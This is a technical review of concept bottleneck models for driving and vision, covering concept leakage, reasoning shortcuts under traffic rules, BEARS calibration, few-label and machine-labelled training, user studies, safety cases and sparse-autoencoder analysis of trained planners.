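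*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage in models without human concept labels by shuffling the concepts so that they no longer match their meanings. A model that relies on those meanings should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a task with ten classes. A bottleneck based on CLIP similarities failed this test and leaked strongly. The steering and distance model of Echterhoff and colleagues uses the same kind of scores, so it may well leak too.

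### A bypass that left the named information unused

An explanation can look convincing even when a model doesn't use it, as a study of pain in sheep shows. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a model to judge pain from the eyes, ears and nose. The model compared each part of the face with clinical descriptions such as "ears rotated backward", then added the result to the visual features. Its attention maps looked sensible, and the internal gate that admits the descriptions stayed partly open.

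Removing a description changed the model's output score by only about 0.0001, on scores between about 1 and 10. Attention was spread almost evenly over the four descriptions allowed for each part of the face, so the descriptions added nearly the same information to every image. The visual features were already enough for the task, and training did not require the model to use anything else.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the bypass, so the decision depended only on eight named concepts. Agreement with the true pain levels, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.578 to 0.524, while a simpler model with no explanations scored 0.609. These differences are small compared with the variation between test runs, and only 24 of the 484 images showed severe pain.

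Removing the bypass made the model use the concepts, but it did not ensure that their meanings matched their names. When the researchers trained the same bottleneck without concept labels, kappa was practically unchanged at 0.528, while concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. Even with labels, the model misused the most severe nose shape, which occurred only once in the dataset. It often reported this shape in healthy sheep and treated it as evidence that they were not in pain. BDD-OIA's rarest concepts are less extreme cases, with about a hundred training examples each, but a driving model could misuse them in the same way without any loss of action accuracy.

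## Training with fewer human labels

Researchers have tried to replace most human concept labels with traffic rules, a few well-chosen examples or the output of other models. Traffic rules cost almost nothing to use, and a model trained with them can still predict actions accurately, but it often learns the wrong meanings for the concepts.

### Traffic rules as supervision

When a rule links concepts to actions, every action label gives indirect evidence about the concepts. For example, if red lights, traffic signs and obstacles are the only reasons to stop, a "stop" label means that at least one of them is present. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained models on BDD-OIA with such rules in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

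| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Forward | a green light, traffic to follow or a clear road implies "forward" |
| Stop | a red light, a traffic sign or an obstacle implies "stop" |
| Both | "stop" implies not "forward" |
| Left | at least one reason to turn left (a left-turn lane, a light that allows it, a front car turning left) and no reason against it (no left lane, an obstacle on the left, a solid line) implies "left" |
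| Right | the same, for the right |

A further rule makes "road is clear" true exactly when there is no obstacle.

Their main model, DeepProbLog, has the same form as a concept bottleneck but uses fixed rules instead of the learned function f. It calculates the probability of an action by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. If "traffic light is red" has a probability of 0.95, "obstacle: person" has 0.90 and there is no other reason to stop, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995.

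Suppose a training image shows a red light and an empty crossing, and the untrained network gives the red-light and pedestrian concepts a probability of 0.10 each. The probability of stopping is then 0.19, although the label is "stop". Raising either concept's probability to 0.99 would raise the probability of stopping to 0.991, so the training loss would be the same whether the network correctly detected the red light or wrongly detected a pedestrian.

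### When "pedestrian" means a red light

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that predicts the right actions from concepts that do not match their names. In the simplest case, the network swaps two concepts, so that "obstacle: person" has a high score for red lights and "traffic light is red" has a high score for people. The table shows what happens when these are the only two reasons to stop.

| In the scene | Concepts predicted | Model's action | Correct action | Model's action as an ambulance | Correct action for an ambulance |
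|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go | go |
| red light only | person | stop | stop | stop | go |
| person only | red light | stop | stop | go | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

Under the ordinary rule, a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights still acts correctly in every possible scene, so no test of its actions could reveal the swap. Marconato and colleagues show the problem by using the same concepts in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. The model classifies a person on the road as a red light, so the ambulance doesn't stop.

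More training data would not help, because the four rows already cover every case. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this on two simple tasks, adding two handwritten digits and telling whether an odd number of three bits were 1. The training data for both tasks contained every combination of concepts. They trained three kinds of rule-based model until they had 30 nearly perfect ones of each kind. Between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut.

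They also show how to count the possible shortcuts. In the example, the network must classify a scene with neither reason to stop as "neither", but it can classify each of the other three scenes as any of the three combinations that imply stopping. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, only one of which is correct. For the full BDD-OIA rules, their formula gives 7²¹ × 57¹¹⁴ × 280²⁸⁰, a number with 904 digits.

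Applying their other formulas to the example shows how much various additions would help.

| Added to the ordinary rule | Solutions with every action right |
|---|---|
| nothing | 27 |
| concept labels for scenes with only a red light | 9 |
| a requirement that different scenes get different concepts | 6 |
| ambulance examples as a second task | 4 |
| a separate predictor for each concept that can respond only to that concept | 1 |

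With the ambulance examples, the model has to identify people correctly. The three remaining shortcuts concern only whether the light is red when someone is on the road, which affects neither task.

Separate predictors remove every shortcut here, as they did in the experiments with digits and bits. But they are hard to achieve in driving because a street image shows the traffic light and the pedestrian together, and a predictor meant for one can respond to the other. This problem doesn't arise with two digits, which can go through the network one at a time.

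### Accurate actions with poor concepts

The BDD-OIA results show both the benefit of using rules and the damage from shortcuts. Each score is an average over ten training runs.

| Model | Human concept labels | Mean action F1 | Mean concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | no | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Rules and entropy penalty | no | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Rules | yes | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Rules and entropy penalty | yes | 0.683 | 0.617 |
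| Concepts trained first, rules applied afterwards | yes | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| CBM-AUC | yes | 0.708 | 0.621 |

The rule-based model trained without concept labels predicted actions about as well as CBM-AUC, the bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts, trained with all the labels. The labels made a large difference only to the concepts. For some actions, the rule-based model trained without labels used the same combination of concepts in every scene. Its concept score also varied far more between runs (a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.001 with labels), which would be expected if the model learned different shortcuts in different runs.

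The entropy penalty discourages a model from relying on only a few concepts by pushing every concept towards being true in about half of all images. The penalty raised the concept score by 0.087 without any labels. However, half is far too high for "obstacle: person", which the annotators marked in fewer than 1% of clips.

Adding concept labels to the rules lowered the action score by 0.032, probably because the human labels often contradict the rules. The rule for left turns requires at least one of three permitting concepts. Going by Marconato and colleagues' names for the concepts, annotators marked these three 1,404 times in total but judged a left turn possible in 5,902 clips, so the rule can account for at most 24% of the left turns. Marconato and colleagues also report that annotators often left the concepts needed for a left turn unmarked, and that all their rule-based models learned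 to predict "no" for those concepts.

The concept scores are probably less impressive than they look. Marconato and colleagues report a mean action F1 of 0.708 for CBM-AUC, but Sawada and Nakamura, who developed it, reported only 0.658, so the two teams may have calculated F1 differently. Marconato and colleagues may have averaged the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no", and "no" is easy to get right for rare concepts. If so, a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.47, more than the rule-based model without labels.

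### The ambulance test on synthetic streets

BDD-OIA contains no ambulances with their own rules, so *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* runs this test on the computer-generated scenes of SDD-OIA. It also measures concept collapse, defined as 1 − p/m, where p is the number of distinct concept combinations the model predicts and m is the number that occur in either the true labels or the predictions. In the four-scene example, a model that reported "red light" for every reason to stop would use two of the four combinations, so its collapse would be 0.5. A low value does not prove that the concepts are right, because the model that swaps red lights and people has a collapse of zero.

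| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Action F1 as an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (rules) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck, some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| End-to-end network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP image features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

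Logic Tensor Networks penalise predictions that break the rules, using a form of logic in which statements can be partly true. The last two models do not predict concepts, so the researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate concepts from the models' internal features. They describe this method as unreliable.

The results for the two rule-based models are the most informative, because an engineer can replace their traffic rules with the ambulance rules and keep the concept predictor. If the concepts were right, the new rules should work about as well as the old ones. Instead, the action scores fell by 0.18 and 0.10. Both models also had collapse scores above 0.8, meaning they used fewer than a fifth of the concept combinations.

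The bottleneck, the only one of the five with any concept labels, had the best concept score but the worst action score.

The network using CLIP features did best on the ambulance test, even though it has no explicit rules to replace. A good score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the right concepts. A large drop in a rule-based model's score is still a clear warning that it hasn't learned them.

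Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. The benchmark includes a program, countrss, that uses the rules and the available examples to count the wrong solutions that would still give every correct answer. A team could use this count to decide whether to add a rule, a second task or more concept labels. The program works on the synthetic streets but not on BDD-OIA.

### BEARS: lower confidence in ambiguous concepts

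A model with a reasoning shortcut is usually confident in its wrong concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) presents BEARS, a method that makes the model less confident in the concepts that a shortcut could affect. The method does not try to remove the shortcuts.

BEARS trains several concept predictors one after another and averages their predictions. Each predictor has to produce the right actions under the rules, and the training objective also rewards it for predicting different concepts from the earlier ones. One predictor might output "red light" for both red lights and people, while another outputs "person" for both. Averaging them gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Both predictors still identify green lights correctly, because no other interpretation fits the action labels, so confidence in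 "traffic light is green" stays high.

The measure of success is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of predictions but right in only 40% of them, the gap for that group is 0.50.

| Calibration error on BDD-OIA | All concepts jointly | Forward and stop | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
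| Ordinary ensemble | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BEARS | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An ordinary ensemble helped much less than BEARS, probably because its members were not required to differ in their concept predictions. On BDD-OIA, BEARS needs 20 concept predictors, and training time grows in proportion to their number.

In an ambulance, a cautious engineer could avoid the dangerous mistake by making the vehicle stop when the confidence for "obstacle: person" is 0.5 instead of near zero. But the ambulance would then also stop at red lights with nobody on the crossing, because the model still can't tell the two situations apart. BEARS also depends on disagreement between its members, so if all 20 predictors made the same mistake, their average would still be confidently wrong.

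The uncertainty can also show which concept labels are worth paying for. In a test on pictures of coloured shapes, training started with labels for ten red squares, and further labels were added for the objects whose concepts BEARS rated most uncertain. After 50 requests, concept accuracy was above 90%, compared with around 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the uncertainty of a single rule-based model. A driving team could choose street images in the same way, although scenes with many small objects are a much harder test.

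### A few labelled examples

The prototype method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia combines traffic rules with a very small number of concept labels. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. The prototype for a concept is the average embedding of its labelled examples. For a new image with embedding z, the probability of concept c is

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_c′‖²)

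where p_c is the prototype for c, and the sum runs over a group of concepts that exclude one another. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for a red light and 3 to the one for a green light, the probability of red is 0.88.

The network is trained to classify other labelled examples correctly and to follow the rules on images without concept labels. When an ordinary network breaks a rule on an unlabelled image, training can raise or lower the scores of several possible concepts by the same amount. With prototypes, the size of each change also depends on how close the image already is to each concept.

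Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with an unlabelled picture of a dog. An ordinary network corrects "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" by about 1.0 each. The prototype network corrects "dog" by about 2.0, "cat" by 0.3, "duck" by 0.25 and "shark" by almost nothing. Similarly, if an unlabelled image of a red light resembles the labelled red lights, the prototype network's prediction should move towards "traffic light is red", even though "obstacle: person" would explain the stop equally well.

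Some concepts need no labelled examples. If at least two concepts in a group have labels, the method places the prototypes of the unlabelled concepts at random near the average of the known prototypes.

### Why digits are easier than streets

In a task with handwritten digits, a model must predict the sum of two digits, but it trains on only some pairs, such as 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. It can get all four of these sums right while reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7. One labelled example per concept raised concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96.

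The sums link the digits so closely that a label for one can correct the rest. Once the model reads 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 determines 6, and 4 + 8 = 12 determines 8. The other two sums then determine 0 and 2. The odd digits work the same way.

However, labels that are sufficient in principle do not always work in practice. Marconato and colleagues labelled the digits 4 and 9, which should be enough to determine all ten, but DeepProbLog's concept F1 stayed at 0.001 until they added the entropy penalty, which raised it to 0.880. The prototype method's success therefore depends on how it uses the labels as well as on the structure of the task. The method also raised concept F1 from 0.25 to 0.94 on images of coloured shapes.

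On BDD-OIA, 126 labelled images reduced concept collapse from 0.82 to 0.35, meaning the model used many more combinations of concepts. But concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, so most of the model's concept predictions were still unreliable. An F1 of 0.16 could mean, for example, that about five in six "yes" predictions for a concept were wrong and that the model missed about five in six of the real cases.

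Labelling 21 concepts in 126 images takes 2,646 judgements, less than 1% of the number needed for the full training set. But a random set of 126 images would include only about one marked "obstacle: person", so someone has to search for examples of the rare concepts.

Traffic rules link concepts much more weakly than sums do. If a labelled example teaches the model to recognise a red light, the rule for stopping gives it no new information about what a pedestrian or a traffic sign looks like. Street images are also less suitable for prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's analysis of shortcuts assumes that all images with the same concept are closest to the same prototype. A digit fills its picture, but two street images with red lights may differ in almost everything else, and the light may cover only a few pixels, so their embeddings could easily reflect the weather or the buildings instead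 of the light.

### Labels from other models

Existing vision models can also save human work by labelling the concepts. Label-free bottlenecks often take their scores from a model that matches images with text, such as CLIP in Echterhoff and colleagues' steering model. A vision-language model can instead answer a question about each image, such as "Is the traffic light red?", and the concept predictor g can learn from the answers. These answers are easier to check than similarity scores because a person can look at the image and see whether they are right.

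Peng made concept labels for driving by combining two kinds of vision model. A grounding model finds the part of an image that matches a phrase, such as "pedestrian", and a segmentation model marks which pixels belong to each object. A program can then turn their output into concepts, for example by comparing a pedestrian's position with the lane edges to check whether the pedestrian is in the car's path.

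Labelling images with a program that combines detections makes it much easier to change the concept set. If a concept is missing, engineers can change how the program combines the detections and run it again, whereas human labellers would have to go through all the training images again. The process is only semi-automatic, because people still choose and define the concepts. The accuracy of Peng's driving model does not show that the labels were correct, since a bottleneck can predict control signals well even when its concepts do not match their names.

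Machine-made labels can also have systematic errors. A detector that misses pedestrians at night will miss them in thousands of similar images, and g will learn to miss them too. People should check a sample of the labels. If about 5% of a concept's labels are wrong, checking 456 random images measures the error rate to within about two percentage points. For all 21 concepts, that takes 9,576 judgements, about 3% of the work of labelling the BDD-OIA training set. Rare concepts need extra checks. Checking only the images the detector marked would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses.

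### Separating recognition from rules

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) uses a vision-language model to recognise concepts and a fixed program to apply the rules. Its method, VLC, prompts the model with a few examples and a question about what is in the image. It then converts the answer into yes-or-no values and feeds these to a logical circuit, which computes the result exactly.

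This separation prevents the shortcut that arises when a model learns its concepts from action labels. The recognition model does not train on the final answers, so its training does not reward calling a red light a pedestrian just because both lead to "stop", though it can still confuse the two for other reasons.

The study compares VLC with vision-language models fine-tuned to give the final answer directly. The tasks involve adding numbers, checking whether an odd number of digits are 1, and comparing the colours and shapes of objects. The fine-tuned models did well on images with as many objects as in training, but failed when there were more, even though the rule had not changed. VLC was more accurate on these images in all three tasks. Larger vision-language models were better at recognising concepts, but not necessarily at applying rules.

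Exact rules do not correct recognition errors. Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect program that checks for an odd number of 1s is right for 86% of images with three digits and 74% of images with seven, since any single error reverses the answer. The rule for stopping is less sensitive to these errors, because if a red light and a pedestrian are both present, the car stops even if the model misses one of them.

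Recognising driving concepts proved much harder than reading digits. Fine-tuning raised concept accuracy on synthetic driving scenes from 0% to 37.33%. This measure presumably counts a scene as correct only when every concept in it is right, since random answers to separate yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. If so, almost two thirds of the scenes still contained at least one mistake, though the individual concepts may be fairly accurate. With 21 concepts, as in SDD-OIA, and independent errors, accuracy on each concept would be about 95.4%.

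Synthetic scenes are a cheap source of training data for concept recognition because they need no human labels. But real driving images have glare, dirt on the lens and half-hidden people, so a model trained on synthetic scenes would still need testing on human-labelled real images.

Machine-made labels also may not fit the traffic rules. If a detector marked "obstacle: person" whenever anyone was visible, the rule that an obstacle implies "stop" would keep the car stopped in almost every BDD-OIA scene. The label has to mean something closer to "person in the car's path", which requires the vision models to locate both the person and the path correctly. It would still record a pedestrian crossing at a red light, which BDD-OIA's human labels do not.

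## What the readable concepts are good for, and whether later explanation can replace them

Readable concepts are worth the extra labelling and lost visual information only if someone can use them. In experiments, they have helped people notice a model's mistakes and give up wrong beliefs about a self-driving car. Engineers can get some of the same benefits by extracting concepts from an end-to-end planner that has already been trained. This needs far fewer labels and no retraining of the planner, but it is harder to know what the extracted concepts mean.

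### Correcting concepts by hand

An intervention is rarely practical in a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in the two seconds someone might need to correct a false "traffic light is green" prediction, and a driver who has noticed the red light would do better to brake. Engineers can instead make the correction later, on a recording, to find out whether a concept error caused the wrong action.

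In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested how well people work with a bottleneck, though not on driving. Each of the 705 participants judged either whether ten emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species was shown in each of ten photographs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support and chose the examples so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

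| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, every kind of support significantly improved accuracy. With sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts did. But people who saw concepts were not significantly more accurate overall in either task than people who saw only the model's answer. The concepts helped most with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer judged 55% of these emails correctly, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts.

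About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). However, this removes the least engaged people from only one of the groups. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

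In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. But at these rates, if a model had 90% of its concepts right, people would correct 3.3 out of every 100 concepts and spoil 4.5. They may have made some of the changes just to see how the answer would react. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers used only six concepts and picked bird photographs in which all six were clearly visible. Someone reviewing BDD-OIA would have 21 concepts, some with doubtful names.

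### Explaining the car to its driver

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested CW-Net, Motional's concept-based system, on a real car. CW-Net starts from a trained planner that scores 146 candidate paths by how closely they resemble human driving. The team replaced the planner's last layer with two small networks and kept the rest frozen. One network predicts eight or ten concepts for each path, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the other computes the path's score from those concepts. In simulation, every driving measure changed by less than 1%.

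Training used at least 500,000 labelled examples. Labelling that many by hand would be very expensive, but many of the concepts, such as being within three metres of another vehicle, are defined simply enough for a program to check.

The team then drove the car on a closed course and a private lot, with the concepts on a screen. In three situations, the safety driver had misunderstood the car:

- **A pick-up zone.** The car kept stopping just before the zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The screen pointed to nearby parked vehicles. When the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again.
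- **A traffic cone.** The car stopped beside a cone while the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. After the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.
- **A cyclist.** The car always stopped safely, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and the driver began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. The planner turned out to have chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

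The concept predictions were not very accurate, with an average F1 of 0.31 and a precision of 23%. The F1 for cyclists was about zero, so the low reading reflected a general failure to recognise cyclists rather than a misjudgement of that scene.

In an online study, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations for 120 people. Those who saw the concepts agreed much less with the driver's original belief (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46). But in these situations the concepts had pointed to a real problem. At a precision of 23%, many of the concepts drivers saw would be wrong, and the study did not test how wrong concepts would affect them.

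### Safety cases and run-time checks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) develops part of a safety case for a network that recognises German traffic signs. In its example, the car hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign, so missing one is dangerous.

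Engineers can require an ordinary network to find a certain share of roadwork signs. A bottleneck lets them also set requirements for recognising the white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol. If the model fails, the test shows which part of the sign it could not recognise.

Labelling took unusually little work because all signs of one type share the same concepts. Checking 43 types of sign against 43 concepts takes only 1,849 judgements, however many photographs there are. But over 50 training runs, the bottleneck's accuracy averaged 97.34% and an ordinary network's 99.06%, so the bottleneck made nearly three times as many mistakes. In the run that Costa de Araujo and colleagues examined in detail, all 285 wrong answers involved at least one wrong concept. The concept set was therefore complete enough, and the errors came from predicting the concepts incorrectly.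 The researchers partly blame their use of hard concepts, which they chose to prevent leakage.

Concepts also allow checks for contradictions while the car is driving. For example, each sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape. These rules would catch one error in which the model predicted neither a main colour nor a shape for a priority-road sign and called it "no entry".

Rules about which concepts can occur together would miss more dangerous errors. The best bottleneck overlooked one roadwork sign because it failed to detect the construction symbol. The remaining concepts were exactly those of a yield sign, so they broke no rule. When the model mistook an ice warning for "keep right", it got seven concepts wrong, but these were also consistent with each other. Street scenes would be harder still, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues warn that pedestrians are much more difficult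 to describe with concepts than signs are.

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a small bottleneck to monitor a separate object detector. The monitor cuts each detected person or car out of the image and looks for parts such as heads, legs, wheels and doors. It then classifies the object from those parts and raises an alarm if its classification differs from the detector's.

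A plain concept bottleneck was too fragile in simulated fog, where its accuracy on people fell to 34.6%, from 89.3% on clean images. Adding a filter that reduces the image to edges kept accuracy in fog at 84.7% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.9 points.

On KITTI, a set of street images, the filtered monitor at first found only 1% of the detector's false or badly placed pedestrian boxes and 7% of those for cars. After Keser and colleagues trained it further on detections they had marked as right or wrong, it found 95% for pedestrians and 56% for cars, and 72% of its pedestrian alarms and 81% of its car alarms were justified. But they do not report whether the monitor still recognised heads and wheels correctly after this training, so the version that works well may no longer be readable. They also do not compare it with an ordinary classifier of the same size, which might work equally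 well. Because the monitor checks only objects that the detector reports, it cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed.

### Extracting concepts from a finished planner

*Driving the Wrong Way* looks for concepts inside planners that have already finished training. Its main example is GTRS, which rates many candidate paths on separate measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area. Just before the rating step, GTRS represents each path as a vector x. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that needs no concept labels, learns to rewrite this vector as a combination of a few directions:

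x ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the directions, and z contains their strengths. The researchers chose a version with 256 directions, which they call neurons, with at most 64 active at a time. It reproduces 99.5% of the variation in x. The limit on active neurons tends to make each one respond to a narrower range of situations than the planner's original features do.

People then have to work out what the neurons represent. The researchers looked at the scenes that activated each neuron most strongly and grouped neurons that responded to similar scenes. They also made heat maps of the relevant parts of the image and removed individual inputs to see which neurons changed. Some groups responded to intersections and others to following another vehicle, while one neuron responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Looking at ten scenes for each of 256 neurons would mean viewing 2,560 images,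 whereas BDD-OIA's training labels required 337,722 judgements. However, some neurons may have no clear meaning, and the researchers warn that heat maps can be misleading.

To connect neuron i to rating h, the method first makes a quick estimate:

contribution = (∂f_h / ∂z_i) × (z_i − average z_i)

The first factor is how much the rating changes when the neuron's strength rises slightly. If a neuron has a strength of 3 and an average of 1, and each extra unit raises the collision rating by 0.2, its estimated contribution is 0.4. For the neurons with the largest estimates, the method then sets the strength to its average, measures the actual change in the rating, and discards the weaker links.

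This showed that the neurons for "car ahead" in GTRS affected every rating, including the one for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars ahead often stop at red lights. A planner that relies on this correlation could misjudge a red light when no other car is waiting.

The researchers also switched off three neurons and tested the planner on NAVSIM. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

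| Measure | Autoencoder added | Three neurons switched off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Enough time before a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |

The planner drove more cautiously, which may explain much of the gain in safety. The original planner had scored 0.524, so part of the overall improvement only made up for damage done by the autoencoder, and the gain over the original is 0.069. A larger autoencoder, with no neurons switched off, reached 0.552, so the choice of autoencoder alone can make a sizeable difference.

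The researchers chose the three neurons for their influence on the ratings, not for what they represented, and they report no comparison with switching off three random neurons. The experiment therefore shows that extracted features can help change a planner's behaviour, but not that anyone needs to understand the features to do so.

Gagvani and colleagues tested more directly whether features that respond to an object also control the planner's reaction to it. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, then strengthened each feature that had changed by hand and measured the effect on braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. A feature that responds to pedestrians may therefore have little to do with braking for them. The same features identified the planned route (left, right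 or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive because the planner receives the route as an input.

Extraction is also less complete in larger models. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, studied three models that combine planning with predicting how a scene will develop. Their best method left about a quarter of the variation in the internal features unexplained. When they used a single extracted feature to locate cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights, the average F1 was only 0.35.

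Tao and colleagues also prevented collisions in two simulated scenes, in one case by strengthening a feature that responds to the backs of cars. But they chose the scenes and the changes after an exploratory search, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activity. Changes this large are weak evidence of what the features do in normal driving.

### Built-in or later explanation?

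The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for built-in interpretability in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because one that did could replace the model. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic-sign results conflict with her position on accuracy, although better training might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

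The first argument is weaker against a sparse autoencoder that is part of the running planner. If GTRS rates paths only from the reconstructed vector, every decision passes through the extracted features, though people may still have named those features incorrectly. If the autoencoder only runs alongside the planner, whatever it fails to reconstruct can still affect the driving.

A further, practical reply from Tao and colleagues is that building concepts into a network means retraining it, so this approach cannot explain a planner already in use. CW-Net reduces the problem by retraining only the last part of the network, but it still needs concept labels.

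Kenny and colleagues also built a version of CW-Net that leaves the original planner in control and displays concepts beside it. They accept that these concepts may be less faithful to the planner's reasoning. This version was running at the pick-up zone, where it helped the driver find the real cause. That case shows that an explanation can be useful without being part of the decision, although the two versions ran in different situations, so this is not a controlled comparison.

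A built-in bottleneck also does not guarantee that the displayed concepts explain the action. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* measured how much of a model's output depends on the concepts labelled as present. A version of CW-Net for the CarRacing task predicted its three concepts with 90% accuracy, but the one concept that was present accounted for 33% of the effect, the share expected if all three mattered equally.

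A standard bottleneck for birds did little better, at 42%. The test switched each concept to "absent" in turn and measured how much the output changed. Concepts that were already absent should have made almost no difference, but they accounted for 58% of the effect. This fits the earlier evidence of leakage. In driving, however, an absent concept can be a legitimate reason for an action, since the car should often stop if "road is clear" is false.

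A redesigned network, CCW-Net, raised the share to 90% on CarRacing, but its average squared error in the controls was 28 times CW-Net's (0.0419 against 0.0015). Both networks could still complete the track. Much of CW-Net's precision probably came from information that "left", "right" and "straight" do not express.

Label quality mattered more than quantity here too. In another version of CCW-Net, using concept labels for only 10% of the data did not reduce the share. Corrupting 10% of the labels lowered the share from 75% to 62%, while concept accuracy barely changed.

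None of these studies compares a bottleneck with extracted features on the same planner. Extraction is probably the better first step for finding faults, because engineers can apply it to the planner they already have and test each suspicion separately. It is less suitable for a safety case, because a requirement to recognise construction symbols has to be set before training, and an end-to-end planner may never develop a separate feature for them. Even if it does, engineers still need labelled images to check that the feature responds to construction symbols and not just to orange cones.
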